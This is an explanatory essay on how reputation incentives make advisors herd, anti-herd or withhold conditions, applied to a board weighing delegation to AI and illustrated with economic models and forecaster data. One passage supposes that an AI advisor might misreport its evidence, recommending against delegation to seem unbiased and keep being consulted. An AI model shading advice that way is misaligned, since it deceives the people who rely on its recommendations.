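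In an example with 100 advisors, half are able. The able ones recommend delegation 35 times and succeed in 28 of those cases. The others recommend it 15 times and succeed in 9. Of the 13 advisors who recommend delegation and fail, 7 are able, so the board gives each of them a reputation of 0.54. Of the 50 who recommend holding back, only 15 are able, so each has a reputation of 0.30, which is lower than that of an advisor who recommended delegation and failed.

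These figures only illustrate the board's reasoning. Once the less able advisors noticed the pattern, they would recommend delegation more often, and the gap would narrow. But Chen proves that, under a fairly natural condition on success rates, a manager who takes the risk and fails always has a better reputation afterward than one who chose the safe option. Managers of either type therefore take too many risks, even if they dislike uncertainty about their reputation.

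The right version depends on the advisor. Chen thinks shared ignorance is plausible inside firms that monitor and evaluate their staff closely, while self-employed people probably know more about their ability than the market does. Experience can also teach people things about themselves that their employers haven't noticed. The head of technology might fit the second version after ten years in the job, especially if they would also run the new AI system, because "hold back" could sound like "I don't think I can make this work." An outside consultant who gives an opinion and leaves fits less well, because ability in Chen's model helps the project succeed.

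When the board can verify the project's quality, managers who don't know their own ability reveal that quality and the firm makes the best choice, but managers who do know their ability still take too much risk.

### Why checking the answer does not produce "I don't know"

The board's question may be one that nobody can answer yet. In *I Don't Know*, Backus and Little (2018) ask what would make an expert admit this. In their model, a competent expert learns the answer to any answerable question and recognises an unanswerable one, while an incompetent expert learns nothing in either case. Experts know whether they are competent, and they all want the client to think they are.

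Suppose half of 100 experts are competent, 40% of questions are answerable, and each question has two equally likely answers. Then 20 experts know the answer, 30 are competent but face an unanswerable question, and 50 are incompetent. If everyone is honest, 80 experts say "I don't know". Only 30 of them are competent, so an expert who admits ignorance has a reputation, or probability of being competent, of 0.375.

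Checking the answer afterwards does little to stop experts from guessing when they don't know. A guess has a 50% chance of being right, in which case the client becomes certain that the expert is competent, a reputation of 1. If the guess is wrong, the client learns that the expert didn't know, and the reputation is 0.375, the same as if the expert had admitted it. Guessing therefore gives an average reputation of 0.688, which is better than admitting ignorance. Backus and Little prove that checking outcomes alone never makes all such experts honest if they care only about reputation.

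The proof depends on how harshly the client can judge a wrong guess. If the client treated every wrong guess as proof of incompetence, fear of being wrong might keep experts honest. Backus and Little rule out this harsh judgment because a competent expert with an unanswerable question has the same incentives as an incompetent one, so a wrong guess doesn't help the client tell which of the two made it. They acknowledge that more informative outcomes are possible without this restriction, but consider them artificial.

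Experts can be honest about not knowing if the client also finds out whether the question was answerable. An expert who said "I don't know" to an unanswerable question then has a reputation of 0.50, because 30 of the 60 experts who could say this are competent, while one who said it about an answerable question must be incompetent. Competent experts can safely say that a question is unanswerable, because guessing would lead the client to conclude that they were incompetent. Incompetent experts also admit ignorance, because they expect a reputation of 0.30 from doing so and 0.20 from guessing. If 80% of questions were answerable, they would expect only 0.10 from honesty and 0.40 from guessing, so the remedy works best when clients ask hard questions.

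The client also needs to check the answers or employ experts who care at least slightly about the decision. Otherwise, experts who know the right answer have no reason to give it.

Backus and Little suggest that other experts could judge whether a question was answerable, as peer reviewers do, and that firms might do better if experts managed experts. The board could ask an independent reviewer whether any evidence available at the time could have shown how the AI system would perform. If the reviewer found none, a consultant who had said "nobody can know this without a trial" could get credit for it.

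### Leaving out the conditions

Advisors can also reduce the risk to their reputation by giving vaguer advice. "Delegate pricing" is easier to defend than "delegate pricing if the system makes errors on fewer than 2% of products in a three-month trial", because the second version shows what the advisor thinks matters. In *Why do experts give simple advice?*, Davies (2022) models an expert who can recommend an action with or without a condition. Only a competent expert's condition helps predict whether the action is good, and experts don't know whether they are competent. The client doesn't know what conditions might matter, so they can't blame the expert for leaving one out.

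Simple advice in this model is right half the time whoever gives it, so whether it turns out right is not evidence of competence. Suppose conditional advice is right 80% of the time from competent experts and 50% of the time from others, and the two groups are equally common. Conditional advice is then right 65% of the time overall. Giving it can raise or lower an expert's reputation but on average leaves it unchanged, as with an answer in the original example. An expert who values equal changes in reputation equally will therefore include the condition, because it improves the advice without lowering the expert's expected reputation.

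Experts leave the condition out when losing reputation hurts them sufficiently more than gaining it helps, as it may when they could lose a client. If the board will keep the consultant only while their reputation is at least 0.50, simple advice makes the job safe. Conditional advice carries a 35% chance of losing the job, but it makes the consultant 15 percentage points more likely to be right. Including the condition is therefore worthwhile only if the job is worth no more than 0.15/0.35, or about 0.43, of what the consultant gains from correct advice. For most consultants the job is surely worth more than that.

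Davies points out that the client can remove this risk either by making the expert's job safe or by making clear that there will be no further work. Either way, the expert can't lose the next contract by giving a wrong answer, though both seem odd as management advice.

### Advice that determines what the board will learn

*Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara and Dupuis, 2019) models a setting in which the more an audience believes in an option, the more people try it and the more the audience learns about it. A film critic who admires a film by an unknown director may still pan it, because readers who stay away will never discover that the critic was wrong.

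Suppose the board gives delegation a 40% chance of being better, and the consultant, whose signal favours it, puts the chance at 55.3%. If the board were certain to learn the truth, the consultant would expect a reputation of 0.468 from recommending delegation and 0.433 from opposing it, and would be honest. But if the board learns nothing when it doesn't delegate, opposing delegation leaves the consultant with a reputation of 0.528, because the advice agrees with what the board already believed. The consultant therefore opposes delegation despite thinking it is probably better.

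A better reputation can give an advisor more reason to be dishonest, because the board is more likely to drop a trial on that advisor's word. Suppose delegation has a 45% prior chance of being the better choice, and the board will run a trial if it puts that chance at 30% or more. If an advisor with a reputation of 0.80 recommends against delegation, the board's estimate falls to 22% and there is no trial. Even after a signal that makes delegation 70% likely to be better, this advisor expects a reputation of 0.809 from recommending against it and 0.790 from recommending it. An advisor with a reputation of 0.286 can lower the board's estimate only to 37%, so the trial will go ahead anyway and this advisor does best by being honest.

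Camara and Dupuis call this the Guru Effect. It is the opposite of the earlier finding that better-regarded advisors can report honestly against a stronger consensus. That finding assumed that the board always learned the outcome. Competing experts and customer reviews can weaken the effect by providing evidence outside the advisor's control. The board might get similar evidence from another company that has already adopted the same AI system.

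Following an advisor too readily can also stop clients from learning whether the advisor is any good. *Pundits and Quacks* (Rudiger and Vigier, 2014) models traders who each have some private evidence about a financial expert's ability. If the expert's reputation is high enough, traders may ignore that evidence and follow the recommendation. Their trades then reveal nothing about the expert, and an expert who knows nothing can keep a good reputation for some time. Eventually prices move so far that sceptical traders bet against them, and traders almost always learn the truth about the expert. A board has no market to correct it in this way, so managers who privately doubt the consultant need some other way to make their doubts known.

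A failure hurts an advisor's reputation more when the client carried out the advice carefully. *Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models a project that succeeds only if it was a good idea and the client put in enough effort. In the board's example, a failure lowers the advisor's reputation from 0.50 to 0.286 if the client makes full effort, but only to 0.444 if the client works just hard enough to make half of the good projects succeed, because poor execution may then be to blame. Making effort easier for the client can therefore lead an advisor who dislikes uncertain income to stop recommending projects altogether, even though each project would now be more valuable. This doesn't happen in every case, and lowering a project's fixed cost never has this effect in the model.

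### Which advice is safe when the question is delegation

The board's advisors could find it safer for their reputations to recommend delegating to AI than to recommend holding back. Most of these models suggest instead that reputation would make them too cautious, because in those models the safe advice is to do nothing. But delegating may save money within months, while the harms build up slowly across the company, for example as staff lose the skill to notice bad decisions. If the company holds back and its competitors don't, the board may see it losing customers but won't see the harm it avoided.

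None of these papers models delegation to AI, so the table is inferred from them, and its figures are invented. Each figure shows how much an advisor's reputation has risen or fallen by the time the board next decides whom to consult.

| What the board sees by then | Advised delegating, rightly | Advised delegating, wrongly | Advised holding back, rightly | Advised holding back, wrongly | Confidence needed to advise holding back |
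|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which option was better, whatever it chose | +0.12 | −0.21 | +0.12 | −0.21 | 50% |
| Results only if it delegates | +0.10 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| Early gains and lost ground, but little of the slow harm | +0.10 | −0.05 | +0.02 | −0.20 | 81% |

In the second row, the conventional case, advisors need to be 66.7% confident in delegation to recommend it, so they recommend holding back whenever they give that option more than a 33.3% chance of being better. In the last row, they must be 81% sure that holding back is better before they recommend it. An advisor who is only 65% sure expects to lose 0.057 by recommending it and to gain 0.0025 by recommending delegation.

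The 81% bar in the last row depends on both the harm staying hidden and the company visibly losing ground. If the harm came to light in time, so that wrongly recommending delegation carried a penalty of 0.20, the bar would fall to 58%. If instead competitors were also holding back and the company lost no ground, it would fall to 59%.

The mistakes a board sees early can differ from one decision to another. A badly designed pricing system may overcharge customers within days, and they will complain. With loans, the bank sees faster approvals and lower costs at once, but borrowers may take years to default. Reputation is therefore more likely to push advisors to recommend delegating loan approvals than pricing, even if they have equally good evidence about both. Before drawing conclusions from a recommendation, the board should ask when each kind of mistake would become visible and whether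 the advisor will still be seeking work from the board then.

Slow harms also give advisors time to defend a decision after it has begun to go wrong. Halac and Kremer (2018), in *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, study managers who privately learn how a project is going and may put off ending it because admitting failure would hurt their reputation, such as a bank manager who rolls over bad loans. When managers learn about a project through bad news such as defaults, the delays tend to be worse for projects that everyone expected to do well. If the board delegates loan approvals on the head of technology's advice, it should probably ask someone else to watch for the first defaults.

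## When advisors gain by contradicting the consensus

The third check is whether the advisor gains anything by disagreeing besides credit for being right. Disagreement alone is not a sign of a problem, since an advisor who reports contrary evidence is giving the board what it asked for. But a separate reward for disagreeing can lead an advisor to move further from the consensus than their evidence supports, which economists call anti-herding. A prize for the single best forecaster has this effect, as in the earlier example of ten advisors, and theorists have found several other rewards for dissent.

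### Showing that one is well informed

People with good private evidence have more reason to depart from what everyone expects. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, credit Brett Trueman with noticing in 1994 that this makes extreme predictions a sign of precise information. An advisor who knows that evaluators reason this way can seem better informed by exaggerating.

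Suppose everyone expects an AI pricing system to add $10 million a year to the company's profits, and such expectations are typically off by about $10 million. An able advisor's private evidence is also off by about $10 million, so an honest able advisor's estimate is halfway between the shared figure and that evidence. A less able advisor's evidence is off by $30 million, so an honest one moves only a tenth of the way towards it. Honest estimates therefore typically differ from the shared figure by about $7 million for able advisors and about $3 million for less able ones.

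If half of all advisors are able and errors follow a bell curve, a board that hasn't yet seen any results should give an advisor a reputation of 0.31 for saying $10 million, 0.39 for saying $13 million and 0.76 for saying $17 million. A less able advisor who honestly expects $13 million therefore has good reason to say $17 million.

In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, Prendergast and Stole (1996) studied this temptation in a manager who makes a series of investment decisions on one project. The manager knows how precise their information is, and the market judges the decisions without seeing how they turn out. At first the manager exaggerates their information to look like a fast learner. Later they change their investments too little when new information arrives, because a large change would suggest that their earlier information was poor.

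Avery and Chevalier (1999), in *Herding over the career*, found that managers follow the consensus if they have no private information about their own ability, and contradict it if they have enough such information. If people learn how good they are by working, newcomers should conform and veterans should exaggerate their differences from the consensus, which is nearly the reverse of Prendergast and Stole's prediction. The published forecasts examined in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2000) fit Avery and Chevalier's prediction better, because forecasters became more radical as they grew older and more established.

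The two models may describe different people. The manager in Prendergast and Stole's model knows their own ability from the start and has past decisions to defend, like a head of technology who recommended last year's AI system and must now say whether to extend it. Avery and Chevalier's veteran is closer to a consultant who faces a new question at each client and has privately learned about their own ability from twenty of them.

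When the board later learns the outcome, advisors who know their own ability don't always exaggerate. Marinovic and colleagues explain that it depends on how much everyone already knows. If the answer is very uncertain, advisors gain little by being far from the shared estimate, so they lean towards the consensus. If public information is good, they exaggerate to look well informed. An advisor might therefore exaggerate more about next quarter's software costs than about the effects of AI over ten years.

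Advisors can also show ability by speaking early. Smirnov and Starkov (2026), in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, modelled an analyst who knows how competent they are and chooses when to predict an event. Earlier predictions are more credible. But any prediction lowers the analyst's reputation in the short run, and a late one lowers it more, while staying silent gradually improves it.

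### Advisors with nothing to lose

Jeffrey Zwiebel's *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation* (1995) explains why middling managers might follow industry practice while the best and the worst depart from it. A firm can judge a manager who follows industry practice quite accurately by comparing them with other managers who did the same thing and had the same luck. It has no such comparison for a manager who tries something new. Managers want to avoid being fired, so those whose jobs are fairly safe but not completely safe keep to industry practice to avoid the less accurate judgement, even when the new method is better.

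Suppose a board scores its advisors and drops any who score below 50. Scores for conventional advice are typically off from an advisor's true level by 5 points. Unconventional advice is 2 points better on average, but its scores are typically off by 15. An advisor whose true level is 60 has a 2% chance of losing the job after conventional advice and a 21% chance after unconventional advice. For an advisor at 45, unconventional advice reduces the chance from 84% to 58%. An advisor at 90 is safe either way and can give whatever advice is better.

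The board can't tell from a bold recommendation alone whether the advisor is excellent or desperate. Marinovic and colleagues cite one study, by Clarke and Subramanian, in which forecasters with the best and worst records were bolder than those in between. A board that has kept a record of past advice can at least see whether a bold advisor's record is among the best or the worst.

### The value of being the only able advisor

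Advisors who know nothing about their own ability may also dissent if clients pay more for the only able expert. In *Herding and anti-herding*, Effinger and Polborn (2001) assume that an expert is most valuable when no other expert is able. If that advantage is large enough, the second of two experts always opposes the first. Otherwise, the second may herd.

The earlier example of the board getting a second opinion shows how large the advantage must be. The prior probability that delegation is better is 0.60, signals are independent, and the consultant has recommended delegation. The head of technology has a contrary signal that offsets this recommendation, and so still gives delegation a 60% chance of being better.

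Suppose being one of two able advisors is worth 1 to the head, and being the only able one is worth V. The board takes both recommendations as truthful and later learns which option was better. It then reaches these probabilities:

| Head of technology's advice | Only the head is able | Both advisors are able |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with the consultant | 0.237 | 0.379 |
| Wrong, with the consultant | 0.204 | 0.082 |
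| Right, alone | 0.440 | 0.176 |
| Wrong, alone | 0.110 | 0.176 |

The head has a 60% chance of being right by agreeing and a 40% chance by dissenting. The expected values are therefore

agree: 0.224V + 0.260

dissent: 0.242V + 0.176

The head does better to report contrary evidence once V exceeds about 4.6, meaning that being the only able advisor is worth more than about 4.6 times as much as sharing the distinction. If V is 1, the head agrees, as before. The premium can therefore correct herding, and up to this point it only makes the head more honest.

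A larger premium alone does not make the head dissent against their own evidence. If the head's signal also favours delegation, delegation has an 84% chance of being better. The head then has a 0.231 chance of emerging as the only able advisor by agreeing but only a 0.163 chance by dissenting, because the dissent would probably be wrong. No value of V therefore makes dissent worthwhile.

The result changes if able advisors share the same signal, as in Scharfstein and Stein's model of herding. Agreement then makes it more likely that both advisors are able, which hurts an advisor who wants to be the only able one. With a prior of 0.50, the head reports contrary evidence once V exceeds 2.5. Once V exceeds 10.7, the head contradicts the consultant even when the head's own evidence supports the consultant. With a prior of 0.60, this second threshold rises to 84, because dissent is then more likely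 to be wrong.

Those thresholds assume that the board still treats dissent as sincere. Once the board realises that the head always opposes the consultant, being wrong no longer hurts the head, just as it didn't when the head always agreed. A smaller premium can then be enough to sustain the habit. At a prior of 0.50, the head will keep opposing the consultant for any V above about 3.8, as long as the board would treat an unexpected agreement as sincere and conclude that both advisors might be able.

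A bonus for being the only one who is right can give advisors a reason to contradict the consensus even if they don't care about their reputation. *Effects of Asymmetric Payoffs and Information Cost in Sequential Information Revelation Games* (Yoon, 2007) models two forecasters who each earn 1 if both are right and lose 1 if both are wrong. A forecaster who alone is right earns more than 1, and one who alone is wrong loses more than 1. If the penalty for being alone in error exceeds the reward for being alone in being right, the second forecaster always copies the first.

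If the reward is larger, the result depends on how accurate the signals are. With a reward of 3 and a penalty of 1.5, the second forecaster always contradicts the first when signals are right less than about 56% of the time, even if both signals agree, because two matching signals that weak still leave nearly a 40% chance that the first forecaster is wrong. With better signals, the second forecaster is honest. If signals are right 65% of the time, as the board's advisors' are on average, the reward would have to exceed 7.6 for the second forecaster to always dissent. A bonus for being right alone is therefore most dangerous on questions where nobody has good evidence.

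Yoon suggests that the penalty for contradicting the consensus matters more to advisors who have good reputations or answer easy questions, while the reward matters more to little-known advisors who answer hard ones. A new consulting firm would then be more likely than an established one to contradict the consensus on the future of AI.

Rewarding disagreement can also make people copy each other more. In *Herding driven by the desire to differ* (2019), people choose in turn and learn from earlier choices. When people like to differ, two matching choices are stronger evidence that the choice is good, so later people have more reason to copy it. A taste for conformity weakens that evidence, and later people rely more on their own signals. If the board announced that it valued dissent and two advisors still agreed, a third would have more reason to follow them.

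### Contradicting one's own advisors

The decision maker may also have a reputation to protect, as when a chief executive must decide whether to delegate and the board judges the executive's ability. In Levy's *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (2004), decision makers with career concerns contradict the prior and other people's recommendations too often. Some choose not to consult anyone even when advice is free.

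Suppose delegating and holding back are equally likely to be better, and the consultant is right 65% of the time. Half of chief executives are able and get signals that are right 80% of the time. The rest get signals that are right 50% of the time. Each knows which group they belong to. If they all chose the option more likely to be better, the less able would always follow the consultant, while the able would follow their own signals and contradict the consultant 41% of the time.

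Contradicting the consultant would then prove that a chief executive was able, even if the decision failed, while following the consultant would give a reputation of 0.44 after a success and 0.17 after a failure. Less able chief executives would therefore start contradicting the consultant too, and contradiction would no longer prove ability. But by then some chief executives would be rejecting good advice merely to avoid looking as if they needed it.

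Levy found that this can distort the advice as well. An adviser who cares only that the right decision is made may misreport their evidence because they expect the decision maker to react badly. For example, a consultant who strongly favours delegation might express only mild support so that the chief executive can adopt the idea without seeming to take orders. Levy's *Strategic consultation in the presence of career concerns* (2000), an earlier working paper, obtained these results without assuming that decision makers and advisers compete for wages or a future job.

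### Blurring a comparison with a rival

Advisors who compete may disagree to protect a lead. *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2023) models two experts who speak at the same time and each want a better reputation than the other. The experts know whether they are able, but the evaluator doesn't and may never learn who was right. Experts with equal reputations can both be honest. If their reputations differ enough and the evaluator rarely learns the answer, the expert with the better reputation has a reason to lie.

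Suppose able advisors are always right, others are right 70% of the time, and the consultant has a reputation of 0.80 while the head of technology has one of 0.40. The board never learns which option was better and assumes both are honest. If they agree, the consultant's reputation rises to 0.84 and the head's to 0.48, a lead of 0.36. If they disagree, the reputations fall to 0.66 and 0.11, but the consultant's lead grows to 0.55 because the board mostly blames the head.

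A consultant who wants the largest lead therefore wants to disagree. Because the head will probably give the right answer, the consultant can make disagreement more likely by recommending the option their own signal opposes. Better signals can strengthen this temptation, since they help the consultant predict the head's answer. The head can't do the same, because the board would blame the head for the disagreement.

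If the board learns the outcome, it may find out that the consultant was wrong. In this example, a 13% chance of learning the outcome is enough to make honesty better for the consultant, assuming the consultant cares only about the difference between the two reputations. Even occasional checks could therefore be useful, provided they also cover rejected advice.

### The wish to seem unbiased

The advisors discussed so far want to look able, but the advisor in Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) wants to look unbiased. This advisor shares the client's interests, but the client suspects that the advisor may secretly favour one option. To be believed in the future, the advisor avoids saying anything a biased advisor would say, even when it is true. If future decisions matter enough, the client learns nothing from the advice.

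Suppose 20 of 100 AI advisors are biased and always recommend delegating. The other 80 are honest and, with a prior of 0.50, recommend delegating half the time. Anyone who recommends holding back must be honest. Of the 60 who recommend delegating, only 40 are honest, so the board's trust in each of them (the probability it assigns to that advisor being honest) falls from 0.80 to 0.67.

Recommending against delegation leads to more trust than recommending it, even when the outcome becomes known. If honest advisors are right 65% of the time, trust after a recommendation to delegate is 0.72 when delegation works and 0.58 when it doesn't. An honest advisor whose evidence favours delegation therefore expects average trust of 0.67 from recommending it, compared with 1 from recommending against it.

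The advisor also cares about the company, which is 30 percentage points more likely to make the right choice if it follows the evidence. Let the difference between a right and a wrong decision today be worth 1, and the difference between complete trust and none be worth T. The advisor gains 0.30 by being honest and loses 0.33T, so it will recommend delegation only if T is below about 0.92. If later decisions make trust worth more than that, the advisor recommends holding back even though its evidence favors delegation, because it wants to help the company later.

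Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki's *Bad Reputation* (2003) shows how suspicion can drive clients away. Their example is a mechanic who knows whether each car needs a new engine or a tune-up. Motorists arrive one after another and see only which repairs the mechanic did before. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, but replacing an engine makes them look bad, so they may do a tune-up when the car needs a new engine. Motorists who expect this have no reason to hire even a good mechanic.

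The problem can start well before suspicion becomes serious. If 20% of mechanics are bad and good ones replace engines in half of cases, the probability that a mechanic is bad rises to 33% after one replacement and 50% after two. Suppose motorists leave at 50%. A good mechanic who has replaced one engine won't risk a second, so the next motorist can't expect an honest repair and leaves at 33%. A good mechanic then has the same reason to avoid the first replacement. Ely and Välimäki show that a patient mechanic can lose nearly all the value of the business this way. They also show that the loss can be avoided if the client has long-term interests too, because such a client is willing to keep using the mechanic while learning more.

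Neither of these papers is about AI, so extending them to AI advisors is an inference. Clients may suspect an AI advisor of favouring AI, perhaps because its developer sells AI systems or because it was trained into that preference. An honest system that wants clients to keep consulting it, or that training has led to act as if it does, may then recommend delegating too little to AI. That advice would look like brave dissent in an industry that is enthusiastic about AI.

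A board may instead suspect that the head of technology opposes delegation to protect their staff's jobs, in which case an honest head may recommend too much delegation to seem unbiased. An AI system could do the same if the board suspects it of excessive caution, perhaps because its developer fears lawsuits. To correct for this, the board has to consider which bias each advisor thinks the board suspects. A board that expects to consult the same system for years is better placed than Ely and Välimäki's motorists, because it can tolerate several recommendations to delegate before deciding that the system is biased.

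### Whether audiences reward boldness

All these incentives depend on evaluators who draw careful conclusions from advice, but real audiences may reward boldness for simpler reasons. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one, while someone who overreacts to hunches predicts them often and is occasionally right.

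For example, in 100 forecasts, a careful forecaster might predict two extreme events and be right about one, while a reckless one might predict 30 and be right about three. The careful forecaster's extreme predictions are five times as likely to be right, but anyone who counts only successes will prefer the reckless one.

Denrell and Fang tested the argument in two laboratory experiments and on professional forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the Wall Street Journal. Denrell (2013) reported in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of extreme outcomes, six, had the worst overall accuracy. That analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation and was the most accurate in the last period, but had ranked 43rd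 and 49th out of 55 in the two periods before.

A post on the investment blog Daily Speculations criticised the study for using only three years of data, from 2002 to 2005, and questioned its main measure. Denrell and Fang counted a forecast as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction, and found a correlation of 0.53 between successful extreme forecasts and average error. The post argued that some of this correlation was likely due to chance, because people who make many extreme forecasts tend to have both more successes and larger errors, even if the two have no deeper connection.

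That objection is fair if the correlation is taken to reveal how forecasters think. It matters less to a client choosing whom to trust, because a client who counts extreme successes will still pick worse forecasters. But the Wall Street Journal figures measure accuracy, not fame or income, and Denrell said he and Fang chose these forecasters because they had no incentive to be optimistic. The evidence that audiences overrate forecasters with extreme successes comes from other sources, including follow-up laboratory studies in which people remembered others' wild bets that succeeded.

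Audiences can also make a reckless forecaster look good by checking forecasts only after a disaster. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared a forecaster who made the best possible use of the evidence with an extremist who added a large constant to every forecast. Over all the outcomes, the good forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Among only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.35.

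A board that reviews its advisors only after an AI system fails badly could have the same problem, because an advisor who always predicts disaster will do well in that review. Lerch and colleagues show that grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted avoids this, so the board should look at every warning an advisor gave, including those that were followed by no failure.

In *Pundits*, Smith and Wooten (2013) measured more directly what audiences reward. They collected more than a billion Twitter posts around the 2012 baseball playoffs and used word patterns to find 1.6 million predictions. They counted a prediction that one team would "destroy" another as confident, but not a prediction that it would "beat" the other. They then related each account's follower count to its confidence and accuracy, controlling for factors such as the account's age and how often it posted.

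Among professional pundits, being right about every game was associated with about 3.5% more followers, and being consistently confident with almost 17% more. For amateurs, the figures were 7% and almost 20%. Because the pattern also held for amateurs, who aren't chosen by television networks, Smith and Wooten concluded that audiences themselves want confidence. Pundits also have more control over how confident they sound than over whether their predictions are right.

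The study doesn't show that confident language caused people to follow these accounts. Many followers probably arrived before the playoffs, and confident pundits may also be funnier or better known. Followers also have little chance to notice who is accurate in a few weeks of baseball. A pundit can be confident while agreeing with the consensus, for example by saying that the favourite will destroy the underdog, so the figures are better evidence that audiences like strong language than that they like contrarians. A board with money at stake also has more reason than a baseball fan to check whether the advice was right.

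## How to test for herding, and what tests on human advisors found

A board that keeps its advisors' old forecasts can see who was right and whether each advisor leans toward the consensus or away from it. The fourth check is whether an advisor's past advice was closer to the consensus, or further from it, than the advisor's evidence justified. This is hard to judge because the board sees the advice but not the evidence behind it.

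Similar advice is weak evidence of herding, since advisors may share the same information or honestly learn from one another. In *Do Analysts Herd?*, Jegadeesh and Kim (2007) argue that several early studies of stock analysts treated similar advice as herding without properly allowing for either possibility.

Comparing one group of advisors with another doesn't solve the problem. If newcomers stay closer to the consensus than veterans, they may be afraid of looking foolish, or they may have weaker evidence, like the honest but less able advisors in the earlier example of profit forecasts.

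### The overshooting test

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, avoided this problem by comparing each forecast with both the consensus and the eventual outcome. An honest forecaster publishes a best estimate, which the outcome is equally likely to land above or below. This must hold given everything the forecaster knew at the time, including the consensus. If a forecaster's above-consensus figures usually turned out too high, the forecaster could have done better by lowering them.

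Suppose the consultant privately expects an AI pricing system to save $14 million, while the consensus is $10 million. Forecasts like this are typically off by $5 million, and the errors follow a bell curve. If the consultant publishes $14 million, the forecast has a 50% chance of being too high. That chance falls to 34% if the consultant herds by publishing $12 million, and rises to 66% if the consultant exaggerates by publishing $16 million.

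The test applies this reasoning to a large set of forecasts. Take the forecasts that were above the consensus when the advisors made them, and find the share that turned out too high. Then take the forecasts that were below the consensus, and find the share that turned out too low. Leave out any forecast that was exactly right, and average the two shares:

score = ½ × (share of above-consensus forecasts that were too high + share of below-consensus forecasts that were too low)

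Honest forecasts score about 0.5, while herding lowers the score and anti-herding raises it. In this research, herding means that forecasts are too close to the consensus, whatever the reason.

Suppose the board has 200 old forecasts of how much AI projects would save, 120 above the consensus and 80 below it. The table shows four possible results.

| How the advisors behaved | Above consensus and too high (of 120) | Below consensus and too low (of 80) | Score |
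|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60 (50%) | 40 (50%) | 0.500 |
| Honest, but savings were unexpectedly poor everywhere | 84 (70%) | 24 (30%) | 0.500 |
| Herding | 48 (40%) | 36 (45%) | 0.425 |
| Anti-herding | 72 (60%) | 44 (55%) | 0.575 |

The second row shows why the test averages two shares. If savings are lower than expected everywhere, most forecasts will be too high, which raises the first share and lowers the second by about the same amount. Optimism shared by all the advisors has the same effect. Shared evidence doesn't distort the score either, because it makes honest forecasts more alike without making them too high or too low given what each advisor knew.

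The test needs a lot of data. With 200 forecasts, honest advisors would score between about 0.43 and 0.57 in 95% of cases, so the last two rows are only just outside that range. With 20 forecasts from a single consultant, the range would be about 0.28 to 0.72, and the board would learn very little. The board also needs numerical forecasts, since a plain recommendation to delegate gives no figure that could overshoot.

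### Forecasters who move away from the consensus

Bernhardt and colleagues tested American stock analysts' quarterly forecasts of company earnings from 1989 to 2001 and found anti-herding. The analysts overshot the consensus in the direction of their private information.

Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2009), in *Do German security analysts herd?*, repeated the test on 77,279 forecasts of annual earnings for German companies from 1994 to 2005. Of the forecasts above the consensus, 61.7% were too high, and of those below it, 54.9% were too low. The score was therefore 0.583, with a margin of error of less than 0.004. It was above 0.5 in all twelve years.

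Entirely honest analysts would score 0.5, so a score of 0.583 doesn't mean that 58% of forecasts were dishonest. If errors follow a bell curve and every analyst exaggerated equally, the score means that their forecasts were further from the consensus than their honest estimates by about a fifth of a typical error. For the consultant above, that would be about $1 million.

In 1998, German earnings were much worse than analysts expected, and 83% of all forecasts were too high. Among forecasts above the consensus, 86% were too high, which alone would suggest extreme exaggeration. Only 18.5% of forecasts below the consensus were too low, so averaging the two percentages gives a score of 0.523, the lowest of any year. Large surprises like this pull the score towards 0.5 when analysts are biased, so analysts may have exaggerated as much in 1998 as in other years.

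Naujoks and colleagues also found anti-herding in forecasts for companies on the Neuer Markt, Germany's exchange for young growth companies, during the technology bubble. Many people had blamed the bubble partly on analysts copying one another. Analysts exaggerated more when more of them followed the same firm, with scores of 0.564 for firms with up to 20 analysts and 0.610 for firms with more than 45. This fits the idea that people try harder to stand out in a crowd, although the American study found the opposite relationship. An analyst's experience and the size of the analyst's employer made no clear difference, which is hard to reconcile with theories that attribute the exaggeration to career concerns.

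The score can't show why advisors exaggerate, because analysts who sincerely overrate their own evidence will also overshoot, even if they don't care what anyone thinks of them. Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao (2026) offer a similar explanation in *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking*. They found that the same analysts, forecasting for the same firms, react too little to news about earnings and too much to news about capital spending. In their model, analysts enjoy believing that their information is better or worse than it is, and distort their beliefs more where doing so does them less harm.

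Exchange-rate forecasters show a similar pattern. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, a European Central Bank working paper, Allayioti and Garratt studied forecasts for nine currencies against the dollar between 1995 and 2024, with about 40 to 50 forecasters for most currencies. Most of the forecasters worked at investment banks. About 77% of them had overshooting scores above 0.5, compared with the roughly half expected by chance. Allayioti and Garratt suggest that currency strategists win clients by being distinctive, because being right alone brings much more attention than being right with everyone else.

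### Evidence that analysts herd

Other studies of the same profession have found pressure to conform, especially on newcomers. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) examined which American analysts lost their jobs. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, those far from the consensus, even when they had been just as accurate. Inexperienced analysts accordingly stayed closer to the consensus. They also published later and revised their forecasts more often.

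The job losses show that employers punished newcomers for boldness in itself, which is the incentive that herding models assume. The newcomers' caution is weaker evidence, because they might have stayed close to the consensus only because they knew less. According to Jegadeesh and Kim, a study by Eric Zitzewitz that did allow for differences in information found that less experienced analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus more than their seniors did.

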